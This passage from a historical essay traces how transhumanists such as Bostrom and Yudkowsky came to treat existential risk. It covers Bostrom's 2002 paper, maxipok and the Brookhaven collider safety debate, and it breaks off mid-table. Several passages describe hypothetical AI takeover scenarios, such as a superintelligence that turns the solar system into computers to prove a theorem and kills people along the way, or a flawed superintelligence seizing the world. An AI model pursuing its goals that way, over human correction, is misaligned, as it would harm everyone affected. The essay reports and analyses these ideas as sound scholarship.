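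Bostrom sounded more confident the following year. In a draft for the Transhumanist FAQ, he wrote that humans would be able to influence the values of superintelligent machines because humans would build them (Bostrom, 1998). He saw no obvious reason why people and these machines could not live together happily, as people do with dogs and cats. He added in brackets that our treatment of farm animals suggested "a much less appealing analogy".

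The Extropian who changed his mind most visibly about these questions was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer. In "Staring into the Singularity", which he wrote in 1996 at the age of 17, he turned Good's explosion into a simple calculation. Suppose computers double in speed every two years because of the work of human researchers. Once machines as clever as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three:

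2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

On these assumptions, speed becomes infinite after four years. The calculation assumes that only thinking slows research down. If each new generation also needs six months in a factory, ten generations take at least five years however fast the designers think. There would then be no singularity in the mathematical sense, though progress could still be very rapid.

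Yudkowsky wanted people to create superhuman intelligence quickly. He thought disease, poverty and death were problems too hard for human minds that might be easy for better ones, so the most useful thing people could do was to create something smarter than themselves. By his own later account, he had assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it, so nobody would need to design its values. He also wanted to hurry because he feared that someone would destroy the world with nanotechnology first.

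Yudkowsky was already impatient with the other Extropians in 1999, when he told them that many were naive technophiles who thought they could take "controlled sips from a tidal wave". The programmer Hal Finney objected that many people on the list didn't believe in runaway artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that he was mostly complaining about people who saw nanotechnology as a kind of Santa Claus, and that his own philosophy had changed quite a bit in three years.

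In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. One history dates the founding to 2005, the year the institute moved to California. The institute's original purpose was to bring about superhuman intelligence sooner. Within a year, though, Yudkowsky had written *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length treatise on how to make such a mind safe.

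Yudkowsky had stopped assuming that intelligence brings goodness. Evolution made people resent their masters and enjoy power, and a machine would do neither unless somebody built it to. By the same reasoning, it would not be kind unless somebody built it to be. A machine with an innocent goal could still kill everyone. Yudkowsky gave the example of an artificial intelligence that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to help with the proof. It would kill people without hating them, because their bodies are part of that matter.

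Yudkowsky proposed making friendliness the machine's highest goal and every other goal a means to it. The machine should also treat its programmers' description of friendliness as evidence that might contain mistakes. It would then have a reason to accept corrections, because they would help it achieve the goal it already had. Yudkowsky later considered most of the technical proposals obsolete, but the problem he had identified does not depend on them. If a programmer describes the goal badly, the machine's intelligence will not necessarily correct the mistake.

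### What the association's documents said about danger

By then Bostrom had brought extinction into transhumanism's official statements. He founded the World Transhumanist Association with Pearce, a philosopher who hoped to abolish suffering in people and animals by redesigning their brains. In the association's February 1998 mission statement, he promised to inform the public about "the benefits, but also the risks" of the new technologies.

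The association's first statement of principles was more specific. *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom 1998), a draft Bostrom sent to the Extropians in March, said it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" prevented the benefits, and that it would "also be tragic if intelligent life went extinct" in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. It also said people would have more success by being open to new technology than by trying to ban it. By April the principles had become *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues 1998), written by an international group that included Bostrom, Pearce and More.

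In *What is Transhumanism?*, a popular introduction from the same year, Bostrom described a range of possibilities "from unlimited bliss to the extinction of intelligent life", a phrase he also used in *Predictions from Philosophy?*. His list of prospects included superintelligent machines, personality pills, the colonization of space and "Extinction of intelligent life". Under that last entry, he wrote that the risks were as enormous as the potential benefits. He feared that terrorists might obtain nanotechnology before anyone had an adequate defence, and thought there were probably other dangers that nobody had imagined yet.

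Transhumanists took longer to agree on what to tell worried outsiders. In July, Bostrom (1998) posted a list of common questions and objections in *Let's work on the FAQ!*, including the objection that people would use the new technologies in war and might cause our extinction. He asked for both full answers and witty one-liners to use in debates. Five days later he posted the question "Might transhuman technologies be dangerous?" without an answer, and one subscriber offered the one-liner "Only in the hands of dangerous people." Later that month Bostrom circulated draft answers to several questions about society but again left the one about war and extinction blank. Aegis, an American activist who helped edit the document, began her answer by saying that some transhumanist ideas concern the development of people as well as of technology.

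Bostrom (1999) presented the finished FAQ in February 1999, in *The FAQ is completed!* The document ran to more than 15,000 words and had at least 50 contributors. He told the list that some objections pointed to "genuine problems", and that transhumanists should take these into their thinking rather than use clever rhetoric against them. According to Bell and Taillandier, the new document warned of "species-destroying scenarios" involving artificial intelligence or nanotechnology. Unlike wars and natural disasters, these would give humanity no chance to learn from its mistakes.

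Later versions of the *Transhumanist FAQ* and the Transhumanist Declaration are firmer about extinction. In the 2003 edition of the FAQ, Bostrom answered the question about extinction with a plain yes, called urgently for the risks to be analysed before they arose, and used his new term, existential risk. Version 3.0 keeps the question and follows it with one about whether people should ban such dangerous technologies. The Declaration changed more. The 1998 version called extinction a tragedy and said no more about it, whereas the version that the association's successor, Humanity+, adopted in 2009 made reducing existential risks an urgent priority that deserved heavy funding.

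Bostrom explained his change of emphasis in a postscript he added to *What is Transhumanism?* in September 2001. At first, he wrote, the main challenge had been to make people aware of what might be coming. Now he wanted to pay more attention to obstacles and downsides, and planning to minimize the risks of accidents and malicious use had become "a central concern". He also worried about a less tangible risk, that people might build a utopia and forget to include the things they cared about most.

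By 2003, in "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom was arguing that the core value of transhumanism was the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living, and that this required global security, technological progress and wide access to the results. He called security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement", because extinction would end any chance of exploring. The 1998 draft principles had described both technophobia and extinction as tragedies without ranking them. Bostrom now treated extinction as the worse of the two, so delaying a technology could be justified if it made extinction less likely.

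The early warnings date from 1998 or before, so transhumanists cannot have taken up extinction only in reply to Joy's article of 2000, which accused technologists of ignoring it. It is harder to say exactly when Bostrom took up the subject. The surviving copy of *Predictions from Philosophy?* is dated April 1997 but includes revisions up to September 1998, and it even gives 1997 as the year the association began. Bostrom had certainly read Leslie's book by then, and he cited it alongside Drexler, Moravec and Hanson.

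### Spontaneous order or international agreements

Transhumanists who agreed about the dangers could disagree about who should deal with them. Max More and Tom Bell had started the Extropians' magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 as students in California, and More wrote the movement's principles. The early ones included boundless expansion, dynamic optimism and spontaneous order, which is the idea, familiar from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that free people can coordinate through markets and customs without anyone in charge. According to Bell and Taillandier, More distrusted every formal political organization, including libertarian parties, and most Extropians preferred private police and private defence to any state. Tom Bell proposed a free community on the open sea as a first step, because colonies in space might be a long way off.

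Bostrom thought that safety would depend on governments. In the July 1998 draft for the FAQ, he wrote that technical obstacles would almost certainly fall sooner or later and that "the really tricky part will be political". Leaders would have to reach and enforce agreements against hostile military uses, or at least delay such uses until effective defences existed, and human survival might depend on their success. The next day a subscriber signing as "jf" replied that by then the nation state would probably be "relatively powerless if not gone".

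Spontaneous order works by trial and error. Bad firms fail, bad customs die out, and others copy what succeeded. A disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to do the copying. Numbers make the problem worse if attack is easier than defence. Suppose 1,000 independent groups have replicators, and each has one chance in 1,000 of releasing something fatal in a given year:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent

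Even if every group is very careful, the species will probably not last two years. Markets don't help much, because a firm that makes extinction slightly less likely cannot charge everyone who benefits, most of whom haven't been born. Bostrom similarly argued in 2002 that markets would supply too little protection.

An Extropian could reply that this arithmetic assumes defences will fail, which Drexler denied. If shields work, many independent defenders are safer than one, since no single mistake is fatal. It is also unclear whom to trust with enforcement. A state that can inspect every laboratory in the world could oppress everyone in it, and states have more reason than most to build weapons. The Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group (1999), an association of space enthusiasts, warned that molecular nanotechnology might first be developed in wartime. That fear is a reason to want treaties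 before a war starts, but also a reason to doubt that governments will keep them.

The two camps were never wholly separate. Drexler admired free markets but wanted democracies to stay ahead and build common defences. More commented on Bostrom's principles and contributed to the FAQ. He later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", a term that still expressed opposition to authoritarian control but sounded less libertarian. The Extropy Institute's *TRANSHUMANIST FAQ* came to include a question about the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

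Bostrom did not require transhumanists to support international control. The 1998 principles described transhumanism as politically neutral, while asking for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". In *Predictions from Philosophy?* he went further than most Extropians would have liked. He wrote that someone who believed only a century-long ban on new technology could prevent a nanotechnological doomsday might still be a transhumanist, as long as she had reached that view by weighing the consequences and not because she thought technology unnatural.

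## Bostrom's 2002 paper and its definition of existential risk

In April 2001 Bostrom spoke about threats to humanity's future at the Foresight Institute's gathering in Palo Alto. The resulting paper brought together the technologies transhumanists feared, the dangers Leslie had surveyed and Bostrom's own work on indirect arguments about survival.

Bostrom soon put a longer, written version online. In his announcement, which the Foresight Institute published as *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked for comments and wondered whether the text might become a white paper for the institute. He said the paper was about what he called existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The published definition also covers outcomes that drastically curtail that potential without destroying all of it. A note on defence spending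 shows that he wrote at least that passage before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had started in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, published the paper on 1 March 2002.

*Existential risk*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, credits Bostrom's paper with introducing the term. His wording, "I call", suggests that he also considered it his own. Someone may still find an earlier use in the same sense, but nothing so far suggests that he took the phrase from another writer.

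### The grid and the definition

Bostrom began by sorting risks according to how many people they threaten, which he called scope, and how badly they would affect each person, which he called intensity. His examples fill five of the six boxes:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

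Probability is a third dimension, which one can add to any box. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or irreversibly and greatly reduces their chance of living "the sort of life they aspire to". Bostrom's examples for a single person included death, severe brain damage and life imprisonment. An existential catastrophe that humanity survives would harm the whole species in the way that life imprisonment harms one person.

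The formal definition leaves out the grid's phrase about aspirations and mentions only potential. As a result, the society in Huxley's *Brave New World* is a catastrophe under the definition, even though its citizens are mostly content and, by the grid's wording, have suffered no terminal harm because they live as they want to.

Under Bostrom's definition, epidemics, world wars and genocides are not existential unless they ruin the future of the whole species. Bostrom wrote that even the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls this attitude callous. It also argues that genocide fits Bostrom's definition, because its perpetrators try to remove some ways of being human permanently from the Earth.

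Bostrom could reply that the grid sorts disasters by kind, not by how wicked they are. He put genocide in the same column as death and said that calling a global risk endurable does not make it acceptable. The loss of a people is permanent, but his definition requires a drastic loss to the species as a whole. The remark about ripples is harder to defend. Bostrom included the Second World War among the disasters that had not determined humanity's long-term fate, yet that war produced the atomic bomb, whose first test he considered the first man-made existential risk.

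### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, named after phrases in T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and a book on relativity by the philosopher John Earman. In one class, which he called bangs, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. For example, a terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it makes anyone ill, and then kills nearly everyone.

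In a crunch, human life goes on but can never reach the posthuman stage. For example, if civilization collapsed after people had used up the most easily extracted coal, oil and ores, the survivors might never industrialize again, though good records of our technology would help them. Bostrom also listed "dysgenic" pressures, the old eugenic worry that less intelligent people have more children. He largely dismissed it because such evolution would be far too slow to matter and IQ scores had risen over the past century.

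A shriek is a posthuman future that realizes only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom imagined that the first person to upload their mind to a computer might use the extra speed to make themselves repeatedly smarter while everyone else remained at a human level. The upload could then prevent anyone else from following and arrange the world to suit its own preferences. A whimper is a future in which a posthuman civilization starts well but gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value.

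A hostile superintelligence does not fit neatly into any of these classes. Bostrom listed a machine that wipes out humankind as a bang, but the machine would itself be intelligent and come from Earth, so intelligent life would not strictly have gone extinct. His shrieks include a flawed superintelligence that takes over the world. Both outcomes are existential catastrophes if the machine does nothing worthwhile with the future. The overlap makes it hard to say how probable each class is. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and gave shrieks a substantial probability, but gave no figure for either.

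### The ranking of bangs

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a simulation in which we are living
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or gray goo
7. Something unforeseen
8. Disasters from physics experiments
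9. Naturally occurring disease
10. An asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom put nanotechnology first because a destructive replicator seemed considerably easier to design than a shield against it. Its makers would not need rare isotopes or large factories, so inspectors would have little to look for. Even a shield that stopped terrorists might not prevent a war between states. The physicist Mark Gubrud had argued that two rivals with nanotechnology would have strong reasons to keep building weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first.

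Bostrom listed nuclear war second, even though he was not sure that it would kill everyone. He pointed out that the world had about ten times as much plutonium as its warheads contained, so future arsenals could be larger than those of the Cold War. He added that survivors living in Stone Age conditions might be no harder to wipe out than any other animal species.

Bostrom's account of the risk from superintelligence is only a paragraph long. He warned that the builders of a superintelligent machine might mistake a subgoal for a final goal. His example, a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem, closely resembles Yudkowsky's, and he referred readers to Yudkowsky's treatise. The scenario requires a machine with a badly chosen goal and enough power to pursue it, and Bostrom simply assumed that great intelligence might provide the power. He thought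 the scenario shown in films, a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability, was extremely unlikely.

Bostrom cited a recent example of engineered disease. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work openly. The virus was harmless to people, but biologists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.

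Bostrom placed asteroids near the bottom of his list because astronomers could estimate how rarely they hit. He cited an estimate that a body at least one kilometre wide strikes the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or about one chance in 5,000 per century. He thought an asteroid would probably have to be three to ten kilometres wide to cause extinction.

There is no comparable record for the top entries. Bostrom gave no probabilities for them and offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. The first and sixth entries depend on machines of the kind Drexler described, which nobody has built. If Smalley was right that such machines are impossible, nuclear war moves to first place.

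### The evolutionary whimper and the singleton

Among the whimpers, Bostrom worried most about one in which evolution eliminates what we value. He outlined it in an eleven-step appendix, which he described as a suggestive narrative and not a rigorous proof. "The Future of Human Evolution", a companion paper he drafted in 2001 and published in 2004, explores the idea at greater length.

The appendix starts with evidence from our own past, in which evolution on Earth led from simple replicators to human beings. Any observers would find that evolution on their own planet had led to observers, so this single case tells us little about where evolution usually goes. Humans are still evolving, but we hardly notice because we reproduce so slowly. Uploads and intelligent machines could copy themselves almost instantly. They could also predict which traits would succeed and change themselves in advance.

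The traits that succeed might not be ones we value. Humans and other primates presumably evolved to play because play was useful, and we are lucky to enjoy it. The most productive activities of the future might be joyless, and the minds that perform them might not even be conscious. Bostrom called those who spend some of their resources on unproductive activities "hobbyists" and feared that full-time workers would outcompete them.

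Suppose hobbyists and workers begin with equal wealth, which grows by 9 percent a generation for hobbyists and 10 percent for workers. After n generations:

hobbyists' wealth ÷ workers' wealth = (1.09 ÷ 1.10)^n

After 500 generations, the hobbyists have only about 1 percent as much as the workers. This would take 12,500 years if a generation lasted 25 years, but only about 42 years for minds that made new copies every month.

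The hobbyists in this example grow steadily richer, though their share of the total shrinks. Bostrom thought they could survive this way if property rights were almost perfectly secure. If property rights were not secure, more efficient competitors would take the hobbyists' resources and the hobbyists would die out. If the hobbyists did survive, whether the outcome would still be a whimper depends on how much value the workers' growing share contains.

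A society could protect hobbyists by taxing everyone else. In the example, a tax that reduced the workers' growth to 9 percent would keep the shares equal. But any society without the tax would grow faster than those with it and eventually displace them. The policy therefore works only if a single independent agent can enforce it at the highest level of organization. Bostrom called such an agent a singleton. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and many different groups and individuals could flourish under it.

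This remedy differs greatly from More's spontaneous order, and it is also dangerous. Bostrom's crunches include a world government that permanently stops progress, and his shrieks include a totalitarian one that permits only a few of the good things a posthuman world could contain. A singleton could cause either disaster, but in Bostrom's view humanity might drift into a whimper without one.

"The Future of Human Evolution" describes two forms the loss might take. Uploads might replace more and more of their mental faculties with efficient modules until nobody was conscious, or conscious minds might survive but do nothing except work. Bostrom also cited a paper by Hanson on a race to colonize space, in which the winners are those who use all their resources to send out more probes. Bostrom thought a distant whimper mattered for near-term decisions because such a race might be impossible to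 stop once it had begun.

Hobbyists might defend themselves without a singleton. Those who understood the danger could work as hard as everyone else until the competition ended, and play afterwards. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi expect future people to understand evolutionary pressures well enough to coordinate against them. They also think star systems may be easy to defend, because attackers must cross enormous distances. Hobbyists who already owned a star could then keep it. But the same advantage would protect settlers who had sacrificed everything to arrive first, so Hanson's race would matter even more.

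### Why existential risks need their own category

People usually manage danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom thought existential risks needed their own category mainly because this method cannot work for them. People's instincts and institutions come from long experience with accidents, epidemics and wars, but nobody has experienced an existential disaster. He suspected that our fear of such a disaster is badly out of proportion to the danger.

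Protection against existential risks is also a global public good, meaning it benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it. If a defence cost $10 billion and was worth $10 to each of six billion people, its total value would be $60 billion. But a country of 300 million people would gain only $3 billion, so it would have no selfish reason to build the defence alone. Bostrom therefore wanted countries to share the cost, and he was willing to consider force as a last resort against those that refused to control the most dangerous technologies.

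Counting future generations makes the harm larger still, by an amount that depends on how heavily we discount future benefits. If we discount at 1 percent a year, a life saved in 1,000 years counts for about 1/21,000 as much as a life saved today. With no discount, the two count equally. Bostrom mentioned the issue in one sentence and, unlike Sagan, did not estimate how many people might live in the future.

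Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. *Endgame Philosophy* reports that its March 2020 search of an academic database found 100 papers on "human extinction", 2,103 on "dung beetles" and 7,166 on "genocide". Little had been written on the subject, but part of the gap came from the definition of existential risk, which excluded the catastrophes historians had studied most.

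Bostrom's estimate of at least 25 percent covered all four classes together and had no stated period, so it is hard to compare with Leslie's 30 percent, which was for extinction within five centuries. Bostrom's estimate also depends on how existential risk is defined. Of two people with identical forecasts, the one who considers a peaceful, stagnant future acceptable would report a lower risk.

Bostrom warned that fiction might distort such estimates. Films often show heroes defeating an invasion but rarely show humanity dying out suddenly with nothing to replace it, so sudden extinction may seem less realistic than it is. Correcting for this "good-story bias" would raise the estimated probability of dull disasters. He also reviewed research on how people judge everyday risks, including a finding that about three-quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver.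 But he found this evidence mixed and doubted that it would transfer easily to existential risks. He described his 25 percent figure as a subjective opinion.

### Whose ideas Bostrom used

Hanson wrote or co-wrote eight of the paper's 104 references, more than anyone except Bostrom. Bostrom cited Drexler and Freitas on nanotechnology, Moravec and Vinge on machine intelligence, and Carter and Leslie on anthropic reasoning. He also cited the economist Thomas Schelling several times, on bargaining, deliberate risk-taking and the discounting of future benefits.

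Bostrom relied on Leslie's book, which he called excellent, for facts about plutonium and mass extinctions, and referred readers to one of its chapters for the ethics of extinction. He did not cite Schell, Sagan or Parfit, though he may have known their work well. He may have learned the argument about lost generations from Leslie or from his discussions with Singer. His references on nuclear war are mainly Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*.

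The acknowledgments include Hanson, Olum, and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute. Freitas and Gubrud, who had both written about dangers from nanotechnology, also commented on the paper.

### Whether humanity has to become posthuman

One of the crunches is "technological arrest", in which a posthuman world proves too difficult to reach. Bostrom concluded from this that without technology, our chances of avoiding existential disaster would be nil, so we should not blame technology for the risks it creates.

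This conclusion follows from the definition alone, so it does not show whether technology makes anyone safer. If humanity lived in peace for ten million years with its present bodies and lifespans, nothing would be missing by Sagan's calculation, but Bostrom would put this future in the same category as extinction. Someone who was happy with that future could accept every fact in his paper and still conclude that giving up nanotechnology would remove the greatest danger with little loss. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that such a definition makes glorious posthuman futures obligatory and treats anything less as failure.

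Bostrom acknowledged that he was relying on disputed values, since nobody can identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable. For example, many people alive when he wrote wanted to become posthuman themselves. If a desirable future had to include many of them, then even a smooth transition eighty years later would come too late and count as an existential disaster, unless cryonics or longer lives kept them available to enjoy it. He added in a note that, on this view, the 150,000 deaths that occurred in the world every day were already part of such a disaster. He didn't try to settle whether the view was correct.

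The best reply to the charge that the definition obliges people to become posthuman is that only a permanent loss of potential counts. People who could become posthuman and keep deciding against it have not lost their potential, and their descendants can choose differently. They would lose it if a government closed off the choice forever. People who don't want to become posthuman can still object to that, just as people who don't want to emigrate can object to a closed border.

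The reply does not work for technological arrest, where nobody has closed off any options. If becoming posthuman is too difficult for us, we may never have had the potential we are supposed to have lost.

Bostrom had a more general answer to the objection about values. In *Existential Risk*, a later account of the concept, he pointed out that a risk is by nature a prospect we evaluate negatively, so we need a standard of evaluation to judge how serious it is. A critic could keep his definition and supply a different idea of humanity's potential. This would make the definition less partisan, but people using the same term could then be counting different events. They would agree most often about bangs. Even there, Bostrom noted, the definition assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing, and if Schopenhauer was right to deny this, collective suicide would not be a disaster.

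Some transhumanists also objected to Bostrom's concept. An essay published by the IEET, a think tank with transhumanist roots, calls it "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he treats radical change as a threat and neglects the opportunities it might create.

### Maxipok and its critics

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, for people who want to benefit humankind as a whole. The rule is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He proposed it partly in response to what he called feel-good projects. People who reduce existential risk usually relieve no visible suffering, so they get less satisfaction and praise than other philanthropists, and he wanted the public to give them more credit.

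Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose one policy makes everyone comfortable but carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, while another requires sacrifices and carries a 1 percent risk. The worst case under both is extinction, so under maximin we would choose the comfortable policy, because life would be more pleasant before the end. Under maxipok we would choose the other policy, because it gives a 99 percent chance of an okay outcome. Since we can never reduce the risk to zero, Bostrom joked, maximin implies that we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

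Maxipok ignores any difference between one okay outcome and another. MacAskill and Assadi think this is a serious fault, and in *Beyond Existential Risk* they divide the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and V the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. If the subscript 0 stands for doing nothing useful and 1 for taking the action, then:

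benefit = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from improving the future in which we avoid it. Maxipok takes account only of the first. In their main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times. If a future without the government is worth 100, the benefit of creating it is:

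(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

Maxipok recommends creating the government even though it does more harm than good, because a 5 percent loss is not drastic and so does not count as an existential catastrophe. If the government made the future 90 percent worse, it probably would count, and maxipok would forbid it. In this example, the government is worth creating only if the loss is below 1 percent, so maxipok gives the wrong answer for every loss between 1 percent and the point at which a loss becomes drastic, which Bostrom never specified.

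This gap would hardly matter if almost all possible futures were either excellent or nearly worthless, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. They quote Bostrom later accepting that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously between good and bad. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would eventually approach the best possible course.

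They doubt that civilizations would converge in this way. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. Different groups might also divide up space, and some might use their share well while others waste it. The future could then have any value from almost nothing to nearly the best possible, depending on how much each group controlled. A small increase in the better groups' share could add a great deal of value, but it would not prevent an existential catastrophe.

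One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter presentation of the same argument, replied that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. The commenter also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most ways of permanently locking in a worse future would destroy more than 90 percent of the future's value, so preventing them would already count as reducing existential risk. Another commenter thought rival governments could agree to avoid ending the world far more easily than they could agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

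The reply that maxipok is a rule of thumb fits the 2002 paper, in which Bostrom called it a "prima facie suggestion" and acknowledged other moral aims. But he also wrote that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind. The world government example is a good reason to reject that stronger claim as a general principle. It is less helpful for making an actual decision, because the right choice depends on whether a new institution would make the whole future 5 percent worse or half a percent worse, and nobody can measure that.

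## Catastrophic risk as a problem for scientists and regulators, 1999 to 2004

Bostrom ranked disasters from physics experiments eighth among the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct. Physicists had already had to answer public fears about one such experiment in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The collider would smash gold nuclei together, and some people worried that it might destroy the Earth. The scientists and lawyers who took up the question were mostly concerned with the lives of ordinary human beings, so a reader could accept their arguments without caring whether humanity ever became posthuman.

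### The scare at Brookhaven

In the 1970s, some physicists had similarly speculated that an accelerator at Berkeley might create a superdense form of matter that would absorb everything around it. A committee met for a day and a half in 1978 and concluded that it would not. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recalls that the committee's report was one page long and that the laboratory director's office later had no record of it. After two physicists mentioned the episode in a 1993 article, the FBI put them on a list of possible targets for the Unabomber, who was posting bombs to scientists.

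The RHIC scare began with readers' letters to *Scientific American*. One reader, Walter Wagner, asked whether the collider might make a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it might make strangelets, lumps of a new form of matter. He added that a disaster was not plausible. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, finds it ironic that Wilczek apparently started the strangelet controversy while trying to calm fears about black holes. In July 1999 *The Sunday Times* ran an article headlined "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

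John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to assess the dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* examined black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets.

They quickly dismissed the possibility of black holes. As Kapusta explains, to form one, all the energy of two colliding gold nuclei would have to fit within a radius of 10^−34 femtometres, whereas a single gold nucleus has a radius of about 7 femtometres. But such theoretical reassurances can become outdated. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that accelerators of the time could not produce black holes.

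Piet Hut and Martin Rees had studied vacuum decay, the bubble of destruction that Leslie later worried about, in 1983. They estimated how often cosmic rays, fast particles that fly through space, had collided with one another in the part of the universe from which such a bubble would already have reached us. For heavy nuclei the number was about 10^47. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the probability that it would trigger vacuum decay was at most about:

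2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

This figure is for iron. Gold is much rarer among cosmic rays, which weakens the limit to 2 × 10^−26. Both figures rely on our own survival as evidence, without the correction for the observation selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom made in 2005.

### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

Protons and neutrons are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. Jaffe and colleagues found that a strangelet could be dangerous only if strange matter was stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to come to rest, a collider could make such lumps, and the lumps had a negative electric charge.

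A negative strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and could absorb another nucleus. If nothing stopped this process, the Earth might shrink to a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet would be harmless, because it would repel other nuclei and gather a cloud of electrons like an ordinary atom.

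The Brookhaven physicists thought a disaster extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. Since strange quarks are heavier than the others, a strangelet should contain slightly too few of them to be electrically neutral, leaving it with a positive charge. Strangelets would also be cold and dense, whereas the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. In one model, a typical dangerous strangelet would appear once in 10^46 collisions, which makes the chance over RHIC's lifetime about 2 × 10^−35. In nearly all the models, older, less energetic accelerators were also more likely than RHIC to produce strangelets, and searches there had found none.

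The physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has no atmosphere, and cosmic-ray iron nuclei have struck iron in its surface about 10^28 times in five billion years without turning it into strange matter. That is far more collisions than were planned at RHIC. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it produced would keep moving and probably break apart in the lunar soil. At RHIC, two beams collide head-on and could produce a strangelet that is almost at rest.

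Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the Moon was a million times less likely than RHIC to stop a strangelet intact. The 10^28 collisions then count as 10^22 tests, and the limit on the risk over ten years is:

2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^22 = 2 × 10^−11

This limit assumes that iron nuclei at lower energies are as likely to make strangelets as gold nuclei at RHIC's energy. If only collisions at RHIC's energy count, the limit rises to one in 100,000. If one of the nuclei must also be as heavy as gold, the Moon provides no useful limit.

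Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a closer natural equivalent to the collider. They considered rare collisions in which two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy meet head-on in space. A strangelet from such a collision would move slowly and eventually end up in a cloud of gas that formed a star. It would then consume the star, releasing more energy than a supernova. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so such events must be rare. The three physicists concluded that the chance of making a slow strangelet was less than 10^−19 per collision, or 2 × 10^−8 over ten years at RHIC.

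This argument also doesn't cover strangelets that last more than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. Those made in space would decay harmlessly, but one made at RHIC would have time to reach ordinary matter and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that on worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. They considered those assumptions absurd and based their conclusion that RHIC was safe mainly on theory.

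### How small a risk is small enough

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, thought that both teams had drawn far too much comfort from their limits. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven physicists had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied such limits by the world's population of six billion. His two main results were 120 and 60,000 deaths, and the same multiplication gives the rest of this table:

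| Evidence | Limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, counting iron collisions at lower energies | 2 × 10^−11 | 0.12 |
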